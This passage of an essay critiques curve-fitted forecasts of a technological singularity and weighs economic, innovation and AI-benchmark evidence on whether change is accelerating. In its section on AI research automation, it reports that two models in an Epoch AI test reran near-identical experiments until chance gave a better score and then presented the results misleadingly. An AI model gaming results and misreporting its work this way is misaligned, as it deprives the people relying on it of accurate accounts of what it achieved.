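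The lists also contain nothing about AI. In 2018, Korotayev remarked that his limit of 2029 was the same as Kurzweil's latest date. He explained in a footnote that Kurzweil's date was for human immortality, which he thought could count as a sort of singularity. By 2025, the same year was being matched with human-level AI. Kurzweil has predicted both for about that time, but a curve that can be matched with either does not predict which one will happen.

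The article answers the objection that biased perception creates the pattern. It refers to the Weber–Fechner law from psychology, under which the felt strength of a stimulus rises with the logarithm of its physical strength. Here, the law would mean that recent events seem more important than equally important remote ones. The article says that Korotayev has shown the singularity is not a product of this distortion, and that applying the law to an unprofessionally chosen list could shift the limit by tens, hundreds or thousands of years. This reply would work if perceptual bias scattered limit dates at random, but the bias that De Vries and Schmidhuber described favours the years just before the list-maker's own time. That bias should give lists drawn up around 2002 a limit within a few decades of 2002, which is where the limits of these lists fall.

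The coincidence also depends on which AI forecasts are chosen. The article says that leading experts expect the first human-level AI between 2027 and 2030. It cites Sam Altman of OpenAI for 2029, Dario Amodei of Anthropic for 2025–2027, and Elon Musk for AI that outdoes any single human by the end of 2025 and possibly all humans by 2027–2028. All three head AI companies. Their dates span about five years, and only some fall in the 2027–2029 window.

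Other forecasters give a wider range. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year when they published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, but their median dates were somewhat later. Lee (2026) compares several predictions from 2026 in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, gives a median of 2050 for AI that beats top experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person. LEAP's strict definition probably explains part of the difference. A limit of 2050 fits Panov's list about as closely as 2027 does, so an author who began with the LEAP figure could match it to the list just as well.

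Korotayev has also published a much later date for the technological singularity. A study he co-authored places it in 2106 and describes the apparent speed of present technological growth as an illusion, according to IQ.HSE, a news site of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. That date does not match the AI forecasts of 2025.

Human-level AI may well arrive between 2027 and 2029. The evidence for this comes from AI itself. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, for instance, drew on trends in the technology, expert feedback and experience of working at OpenAI. A curve fitted to events such as the appearance of reptiles, the use of stone tools and the fall of the Communist bloc has an uncertainty of decades, so it adds almost nothing to that evidence and can't raise the probability to near certainty.

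## Why the singularity is a limit that is never reached

No event on the list would fall on the limit date, even if someone could calculate that date exactly. In the invented list that converges on the year 200, each gap takes up half of the time that remains, so every event comes before the year 200, and that year would arrive without a key event.

Writers on the singularity often run together four separate claims:

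- In a converging series, every event comes before the limit date.
- A hyperbola has no value at its limit date, because its formula divides by zero there.
- An exponential has no limit date, because it has a finite value at every date.
- Energy, people, computation and other physical quantities stay finite, whatever curve describes them.

In a passage of his 2005 book that Korotayev quotes, Kurzweil explains that a hyperbola, in which a constant is divided by ever smaller numbers, "never actually achieves an infinite value". Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil printed this curve a few pages after his countdown chart without noticing that the two have the same shape.

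Modis explains in a footnote to his 2012 chapter that the gaps between milestones can shrink forever without reaching zero and still have a finite sum. By his exponential fit, milestones would arrive every six days by 2022, and "infinite change" would follow in less than a year. Each gap in that fit is about 2.1 times shorter than the one before, so infinite change would actually follow in about eleven days, the sum of a six-day gap and all the gaps after it. The formula still gives a finite rate at every moment before those eleven days end.

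A hyperbola with a limit in 2029 predicts a finite rate of events for every year before 2029, but no rate for 2029 itself. The predicted rates can be wrong long before the limit. Physics caps energy use directly, but not the rate of events, because whoever compiles the list can always name more of them. It caps that rate only if each revolution needs a minimum amount of time or resources.

### Counting down to 2029

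Korotayev's fit to Modis's milestones, when rounded, gives an event rate of 2/(2029 − t), so each gap between events is half the time left before the limit. The table puts the limit at the start of 2029.

| Date | Time left | Gap between revolutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 80 years | 40 years |
| 1979 | 50 years | 25 years |
| 2009 | 20 years | 10 years |
| 2019 | 10 years | 5 years |
| 2028 | 1 year | 6 months |
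| 31 December 2028 | 1 day | 12 hours |

The formula gives absurd results well before it reaches infinity. The gap between revolutions would shrink to one second after only 29 more, counting from the Internet in 1995, and Modis found 28 in the whole history of the universe.

Revolutions also take time to spread. If a revolution needs at least ten years, the formula must fail by about 2009, when the predicted gap drops below ten years, or by 1979 if it needs a generation of 25 years. Ten years is a reasonable figure for technology people have to learn to use. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, notes that personal computers took about ten years to raise workers' productivity.

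Revolutions can overlap, as when people took up mobile phones while still getting used to the Internet, but for the formula to hold up to the limit, the overlap would have to keep growing. If each revolution takes ten years, three or four would be under way at once one year before the limit. One day before it, there would be about twelve, most of them begun within the final year. Overlap also conflicts with Modis's definition of importance, which assumes that the world doesn't change between one milestone and the next.

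A better reply is that revolutions may spread faster in future, especially if machines carry them out without waiting for people. Each would still take some minimum time, because a signal travelling at the speed of light needs about a fifteenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth. If that were the only constraint, the formula could hold until a fraction of a second before the limit. The minimum-duration argument proves that the formula fails at some point, but it puts the failure around 2009 only if revolutions have to spread at a human pace.

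### Bess's eight-hour century

The historian Michael Bess made a similar calculation in *Appendix L*, which contains material he cut from a book. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that all the technological progress of the twentieth century would fit into twenty years at the pace of the year 2000. Kurzweil expected the same amount of progress to take another fourteen years, and then seven. Bess keeps halving the period. The fifteenth begins almost 28 years after the start and would fit a century of progress into about eight hours.

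Bess attributes this to "the nature of exponential trends", but the periods in his series shorten faster than they would under an exponential trend. Kurzweil writes in his book that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The table compares Bess's periods with how long each would take at that pace.

| Period | Halving each time | Rate doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 years | 12.5 years |
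| 2 | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 4 | 1.75 years | 3.4 years |
| 15 | 7.5 hours | 11 months |
| All later periods together | 7.5 hours | No limit |

Kurzweil's figures of fourteen and seven years fit both columns roughly, but by the fifteenth period the columns differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Bess's calculation is a good objection to endless halving, but it doesn't refute steady exponential growth, which has no limit date and would reach the fifteenth period in the 2040s.

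Bess's other example is a better argument against an exponential, because it shows that even growth with no mathematical limit ends when the material runs out. In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits causes two more to split, and the number keeps doubling until the explosion uses up the fuel or blows it apart. Bess says that this works for "many hundreds of cycles", but a kilogram of uranium has enough atoms for only about eighty doublings, and two hundred would take more atoms than the Earth contains.

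### An inflection point

Hardly anyone expects growth to become literally infinite, so the limit date must mean something else. Modis, Korotayev and LePoire all expect growth to pass an inflection point and then slow, but they differ in how much they rely on the extrapolation.

Modis bases his forecast on a ceiling for accumulated complexity, not on the hyperbola's limit date. In his original fit, complexity stood at 50.1 per cent of that ceiling in 1990, so about as much change lay ahead as behind, with longer and longer gaps between milestones. This forecast still relies on extrapolation, because the 50.1 per cent figure depends on the estimate of the ceiling.

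Korotayev accepts the hyperbolic curve and interprets its limit date as a sign that the old trend is ending. His evidence for a slowdown comes mainly from world population and economic output. That evidence does not depend on the calculated limit of 2029, which adds only a rough date for the end of the trend.

LePoire uses the limit date as an outer bound. Growth follows the hyperbola until it meets some constraint, such as a shortage of energy, and then continues more slowly. He asks how close a society can get to the limit date before growth slows, and compares the attempt to early nuclear experiments known as "tickling the dragon's tail", in which physicists, two of whom died, brought pieces of a bomb core as close as they dared to a runaway chain reaction.

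In LePoire's account, the inflection point depends on circumstances. Without coal and oil, the industrial revolution might have stalled, and growth would have slowed at a lower level. With plentiful nuclear power after the Second World War, the acceleration might have lasted for another stage. But energy may not be the only constraint. If society could not absorb new technology any faster, more energy would bring chaos instead of progress. LePoire expects progress to continue after the inflection point, with less of the stress that rapid change causes.

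The limit date is a poor guide to when such a turning point comes, as LePoire's equation for nested growth, dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]², can show. Suppose complexity reached a tenth of its ceiling in 1900 and its inflection point in 2000. At any date, an observer could calculate a limit date from the current growth rate by assuming a simple hyperbola.

| Year of observation | Complexity as share of ceiling | Calculated limit date |
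|---|---|---|
| 1186 | 1% | 1954 |
| 1900 | 10% | 1993 |
| 1963 | 25% | 2017 |
| 2000 | 50% | 2060 |

The inflection point is the same in every row, but the calculated limit ranges from 46 years before it to 60 years after it. A forecaster who treats the limit as the inflection point could therefore be wrong by decades in either direction, even if growth levels off as LePoire's equation describes.

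### An "essential" singularity

In *Technological Singularity*, Potapov distinguishes a "True Singularity", where complexity becomes infinite, from an "Essential Singularity", after which the most advanced systems are finite but far more complex than any that exist now. He considers the first physically impossible and calls its date a "virtual time point". He argues that something close enough to infinite would have the same practical effect on people living through the change.

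His prediction depends heavily on extrapolation, because it requires a high ceiling and an inflection point that is still decades away. Thirty more years of doubling every two years would multiply a quantity by about 33,000, but a quantity already at half its ceiling can double only once more.

Potapov wrote in 2018 that he saw no sign of deceleration and inferred that the inflection point still lay ahead. Growth on an S-curve keeps speeding up until the inflection point, so an observer one year before it would see no deceleration either. The lack of a slowdown therefore cannot show that decades of acceleration remain.

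The idea of an essential singularity is also hard to test. Von Neumann described the singularity as a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, and Potapov admits that by this description it may already have happened.

### An event horizon

Kurzweil compares his singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which light cannot escape. Density at the horizon is finite, but an outsider has difficulty seeing past it. He argues that people today can likewise reason about life after the singularity but cannot see it clearly, because the transformation will be so deep.

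Kurzweil agrees that exponential growth is smooth and has no special point. He gives the example of the early Internet, which doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, then 40,000 and 80,000, and mattered to only a few thousand scientists. Ten years later, three doublings took it from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed the world. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic graph. Kurzweil therefore has to judge separately when the effects become large enough to count as the singularity. His forecast doesn't depend on the event lists or their limit date, but it still extrapolates the price of computing.

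The comparison with a black hole is loose because an event horizon does not retreat as a traveller approaches, whereas the limit of what people can foresee moves forward with them. People in 1900 could not picture the year 2000 clearly. Kurzweil could answer that this limit gets closer as change speeds up, so people who could once foresee a century ahead can later foresee only a few years. Researchers could test that by checking whether later long-range forecasts are less accurate than earlier ones.

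The hyperbola is better compared to general relativity's description of a black hole, which gives an infinite density at the centre. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory breaks down there.

Some authors still give the extrapolated date a special meaning. Nazaretyan uses it to forecast a "polyfurcation" around mid-century, a point at which history could branch in several directions. Akaev and colleagues use it to support their date for human-level AI. An error in the fitted date would therefore undermine their forecasts more than Kurzweil's or LePoire's.

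### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Most of these forecasts disagree about how much growth remains, which data from before an inflection point can barely show. A logistic curve has the formula

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, k the steepness and t₀ the date of the inflection point. Long before t₀, this is almost exactly

X(t) ≈ M e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

which is an ordinary exponential. Early data can determine k and the combined factor M e^(−kt₀), but they can't separate M from t₀. If the ceiling is twice as high and the inflection point comes one doubling time later, the early part of the curve stays the same. For a quantity that doubles every two years, a ceiling a thousand times higher delays the inflection point by only about twenty years.

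Modis calculated how long an exponential and an S-curve stay close. When the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent higher. At 25 per cent it is a third higher, and at the inflection point it is twice as high. Modis also found that an exponential and an S-curve fitted total US oil production about equally well from 1859 to 1951. They separated only after the S-curve had passed about a fifth of its ceiling.

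Modis concludes that a trend that still looks exponential has at least sevenfold growth left, but his calculation gives no maximum. To set a maximum, he relies on a rule of thumb that nothing below a tenth of its final size can have a serious impact on society, just as a seedling below a tenth of its final height is vulnerable to rabbits. But a technology can transform society long before it stops growing, and the formula for an S-curve does not rule this out.

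Modis's own forecasts in the 2012 chapter show how hard ceilings are to estimate. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow by a factor of eight at most. Intel's Poulson chip, due that year, had 3.1 billion, so the ceiling would have been about 25 billion. The leading AI processor of 2024 has 208 billion. It is a different kind of chip and joins two pieces of silicon, but even one piece has about four times as many transistors as his ceiling.

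Modis also thought that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but it has since passed 90 per cent. Growth had already slowed in this case, so even an apparent plateau can be temporary. Modis allows for this in general, since he thinks one S-curve can follow another, but that makes it harder to tell whether a slowdown in the milestones would be final.

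His forecast for AIDS was more accurate. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3 per cent of all US deaths, and the figures followed his curve until the mid-1990s. By 1988 AIDS already caused about 1 per cent of deaths, so the curve was close to its inflection point, where forecasters can begin to estimate the ceiling from the data.

The opposite happened when Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ. The ceiling came out at 1.75 trillion people, about 170 times the peak that demographers now project. He gives an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way, which still leaves a minimum of over 400 billion. In the same passage, he writes that the population had reached 23 per cent of its ceiling, which would put the ceiling at only about 26 billion, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The stated uncertainty also holds only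 if growth keeps to a single logistic curve.

Hyperbolic growth with a ceiling, as in LePoire's equation, has the same problem. Even precise dates for agriculture or the steam engine could not show whether growth would level off in 1990, as Modis thinks, or continue for decades, as Potapov and Kurzweil expect. Only data from the years when these forecasts diverge can distinguish between them.

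## Evidence on whether change is still accelerating

Modis and Korotayev think change has passed its inflection point or soon will, while Potapov and Kurzweil expect it to keep speeding up for decades. Recent data can help decide between these views, but only if "slowing" is clearly defined. A quantity stops growing hyperbolically when its percentage growth rate stops rising, but it passes an inflection point only when the amount added each year starts to shrink, which can be decades later. World population has done both, but world output has not.

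### Output since the early 1970s

According to World Bank figures, world output grew by just over 5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1973 and has grown by about 3 per cent a year since. Growth in output per person fell from more than 3 per cent a year to about 1.5 per cent, so slower population growth explains only a small part of the slowdown.

Actual growth rules out the hyperbola that Korotayev and his colleagues once fitted to world output, with a limit in 2005. Even a simple hyperbola with that limit would have required output to grow by 10 per cent in 1995 and 20 per cent in 2000, but it grew by about 3 and 4.5 per cent. If growth stayed at 3 per cent, a forecaster who assumed a simple hyperbola would always place the limit 33 years ahead.

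However, the world economy is now so much larger that it adds about three times as much output each year as it did in the mid-1960s. Its growth no longer follows the hyperbola, but it has not passed an inflection point.

The United States is a better guide to the pace of new technology, because poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting what already exists. American output per hour grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and 1.5 per cent from then until 1995. Growth rose to about 3 per cent a year for a decade, largely because of computers, then fell back to 1.5 per cent until 2019. Since then it has been about 2 per cent. This record does not look like steady acceleration, though a forecaster in 2000 could easily have mistaken the computer boom for the start of it.

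### Huebner's count of innovations

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a reference book, *The History of Science and Technology*, and divided the number in each year by world population. The rate peaked in 1873, at about 16 events a year per billion people on his fitted curve, and had fallen to about 7 by the mid-1990s. He estimated that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit and would reach 95 per cent in 2038.

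Huebner measured innovation per person, whereas Modis and Panov counted events for the whole world. Multiplying Huebner's curve by population gives about 22 events a year in 1873 and 41 around 1980, when the total peaks. The worldwide rate of innovation therefore nearly doubled while innovation per person was mostly declining. A hyperbola with its limit in 2029 would have tripled over the same period, so these data are still evidence against such a curve.

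In *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), Kurzweil objected that Huebner had used an "arbitrary list", a complaint others had made about Kurzweil's own charts. Huebner had conceded that the choice of events was subjective but thought this would do no harm if the editors applied the same standard throughout. A consistent standard is hard to keep in a book of limited length. If the editors had chosen equal numbers of events for 1873 and 1999, the count per person would have fallen by three-quarters simply because the population had grown fourfold.

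The futurist John Smart suggested to Adler that innovation was becoming harder to see because more of it now happens inside computers and supply chains. Huebner replied that anything historians of technology fail to notice is probably minor, but historians often take decades to recognize what was important. Huebner also argued that his list was generous to recent times, since it included 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions. Such uneven entries make a small change in the rate hard to interpret.

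Other lists give some support to Huebner's index. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.865 between the index and figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. But Murray's survey stops at 1950, so it can't confirm a decline after that.

Patent counts avoid the problem of choosing events. Huebner found that patents granted to US residents, divided by the US population, peaked in 1916. Reason's *Creative Accounting* notes that the rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999. By 2019 it had passed the peak, with US residents receiving about 167,000 patents, or some 510 per million people, compared with somewhat under 400 in 1916. Patent law and companies' reasons for patenting have changed too much for this to prove that Americans are more inventive than they were in 1916, but the patent data, Huebner's second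 body of evidence, no longer show a decline.

### More researchers for the same growth

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers, after adjusting for researchers' pay. In the United States, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years. Computer chips kept doubling in density at a steady pace, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

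This result undermines the simplest explanation of hyperbolic growth. Kremer's argument that more people bring proportionally faster progress assumes that research productivity stays constant. If productivity halves every 13 years, research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth steady, and rise faster than that for growth to accelerate.

Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund found similar declines among firms in China and Germany. By contrast, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), by Teresa Fort and four co-authors, followed the patents of American firms over 46 years and found that researchers had become more productive at patenting. The link between patents and firms' growth was fairly stable, and the slowdown came from a fall in growth unrelated to patents. If this is right, research productivity may not be falling, and something else may be slowing economic growth.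 But the study measures ideas by counting patents, which is an imperfect measure.

### What AI models can do

Most of the evidence for renewed acceleration comes from AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on software tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the human completion time at which the model has an even chance of success, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

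The table's figures up to early 2026 come from Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). The last row comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Year | Model | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
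| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The recent figures are less precise than they look. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR's updated tests, which include much longer tasks, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

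Progress has certainly sped up. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019 but 130.8 days for models released since 2023. Faisal's November figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. These periods overlap, so they don't show three separate accelerations. From 2022 to 2025, the yearly figures in the table rose by factors of 8, 10 and 9, which is close to a fast but steady exponential. METR also found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. METR rejected a logistic curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown, but a logistic curve wouldn't show one this early.

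Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that forecasters had mostly expected less progress. He had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

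Forecasters did worse on some tests and in some years than in others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for 2025 were close on most tests, including FrontierMath, where forecasters expected 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. A result that beats a forecast shows acceleration only if the forecaster had correctly extended the earlier trend. Todd says he had often aimed halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. Progress then stayed on the faster trend, so his forecasts were too cautious even without further acceleration.

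### Whether AI speeds up its own development

A rising growth rate needs feedback, and AI could provide it by doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence that this has begun. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at the company have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the gain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders must therefore rely heavily on METR's judgement.

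Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could do AI research alone. Epoch AI, the research group that published the test, gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training method, then compared their results with a recent human-designed method that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then presented the results misleadingly.

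The two findings are compatible because AI can double the speed of a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people still choose what to study. The Epoch test also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that newer models do far better than those of a year earlier. But judgement remains a weakness. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

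Work inside companies is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models were given tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. These results are better evidence of how capable the models are than of how fast they are improving, though Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.

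### Why one fast technology does not settle the matter

Technologies have improved very quickly before without accelerating the whole economy. Kurzweil puts the gain in computing per dollar since 2005 at 11,200-fold, yet American productivity grew more slowly in those years than in the decade before. As computing became cheaper, more of the cost of most goods came from work computers did little to improve, such as building houses or caring for the sick.

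AI's direct share of the economy is still small. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year by July 2026, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of world output. People used AI for about 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025. Even if AI had cut the time for all those tasks to zero, output per hour would have risen by about 6 per cent, equal to four years of growth at 1.5 per cent. AI would have to spread to much more of the economy, or produce discoveries that raise output elsewhere, to change the long-run trend. Todd finds no large effect on output or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

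Building a data centre counts as output whether or not its computers prove useful, so spending on AI can raise output before anyone benefits from using it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US output growth in the first half of 2025. Much of the equipment was imported, so the net contribution was smaller.

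The benefits may also take years to appear. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned factories around the new motors. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that statistics understate productivity during such a reorganization, because firms spend money on new skills and methods that accountants don't record as investment. The statistics overstate productivity later, when this investment pays off.

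So weak output figures in 2026 are poor evidence that AI will have little effect. But someone could use the same reasoning to defend a belief in acceleration for forty years. Anyone who thinks change is speeding up should expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, and should start to doubt that view if AI's effects on output are still hard to find in the late 2030s.

### What to watch over the next decade

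If world output growth were above 5 per cent and still rising in the mid-2030s, that would be strong evidence of acceleration, since it would exceed the pace of the 1960s. A few years of fast growth would not be enough, as the American boom after 1995 shows. The sign of an inflection point would be the world economy adding less output each year than it does now. If growth slowed gradually from 3 per cent, it would have to fall below about 2.3 per cent by 2036 for that to happen. Growth that stayed near 3 per cent would not be evidence of either acceleration or an inflection point.

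For AI progress to be faster than exponential, the doubling time would need to keep shrinking, including on work that requires judgement and has no automatic score. If it stayed at a few months, progress would be very fast but exponential, and if it lengthened while spending continued to rise, that would favour an inflection. Spending matters because, as *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) points out, benchmark curves cannot show whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or a result of higher spending. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* says that automated research could meet obstacles that slow it down. Owen and Bye plan to repeat their test, and a model that matched new human methods without having seen them would remove one such obstacle.

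Research productivity would also be a good measure if economists counted the cost of computing along with researchers' pay. An end to the long decline in research productivity would suggest that AI was making discoveries easier, not just increasing the number of attempts.

New milestones would be weaker evidence. Modis expects no milestone as important as AI until about 2050, so several such milestones before 2036 would count against his forecast. They would count only if people who did not know the forecast had agreed beforehand on what would qualify.
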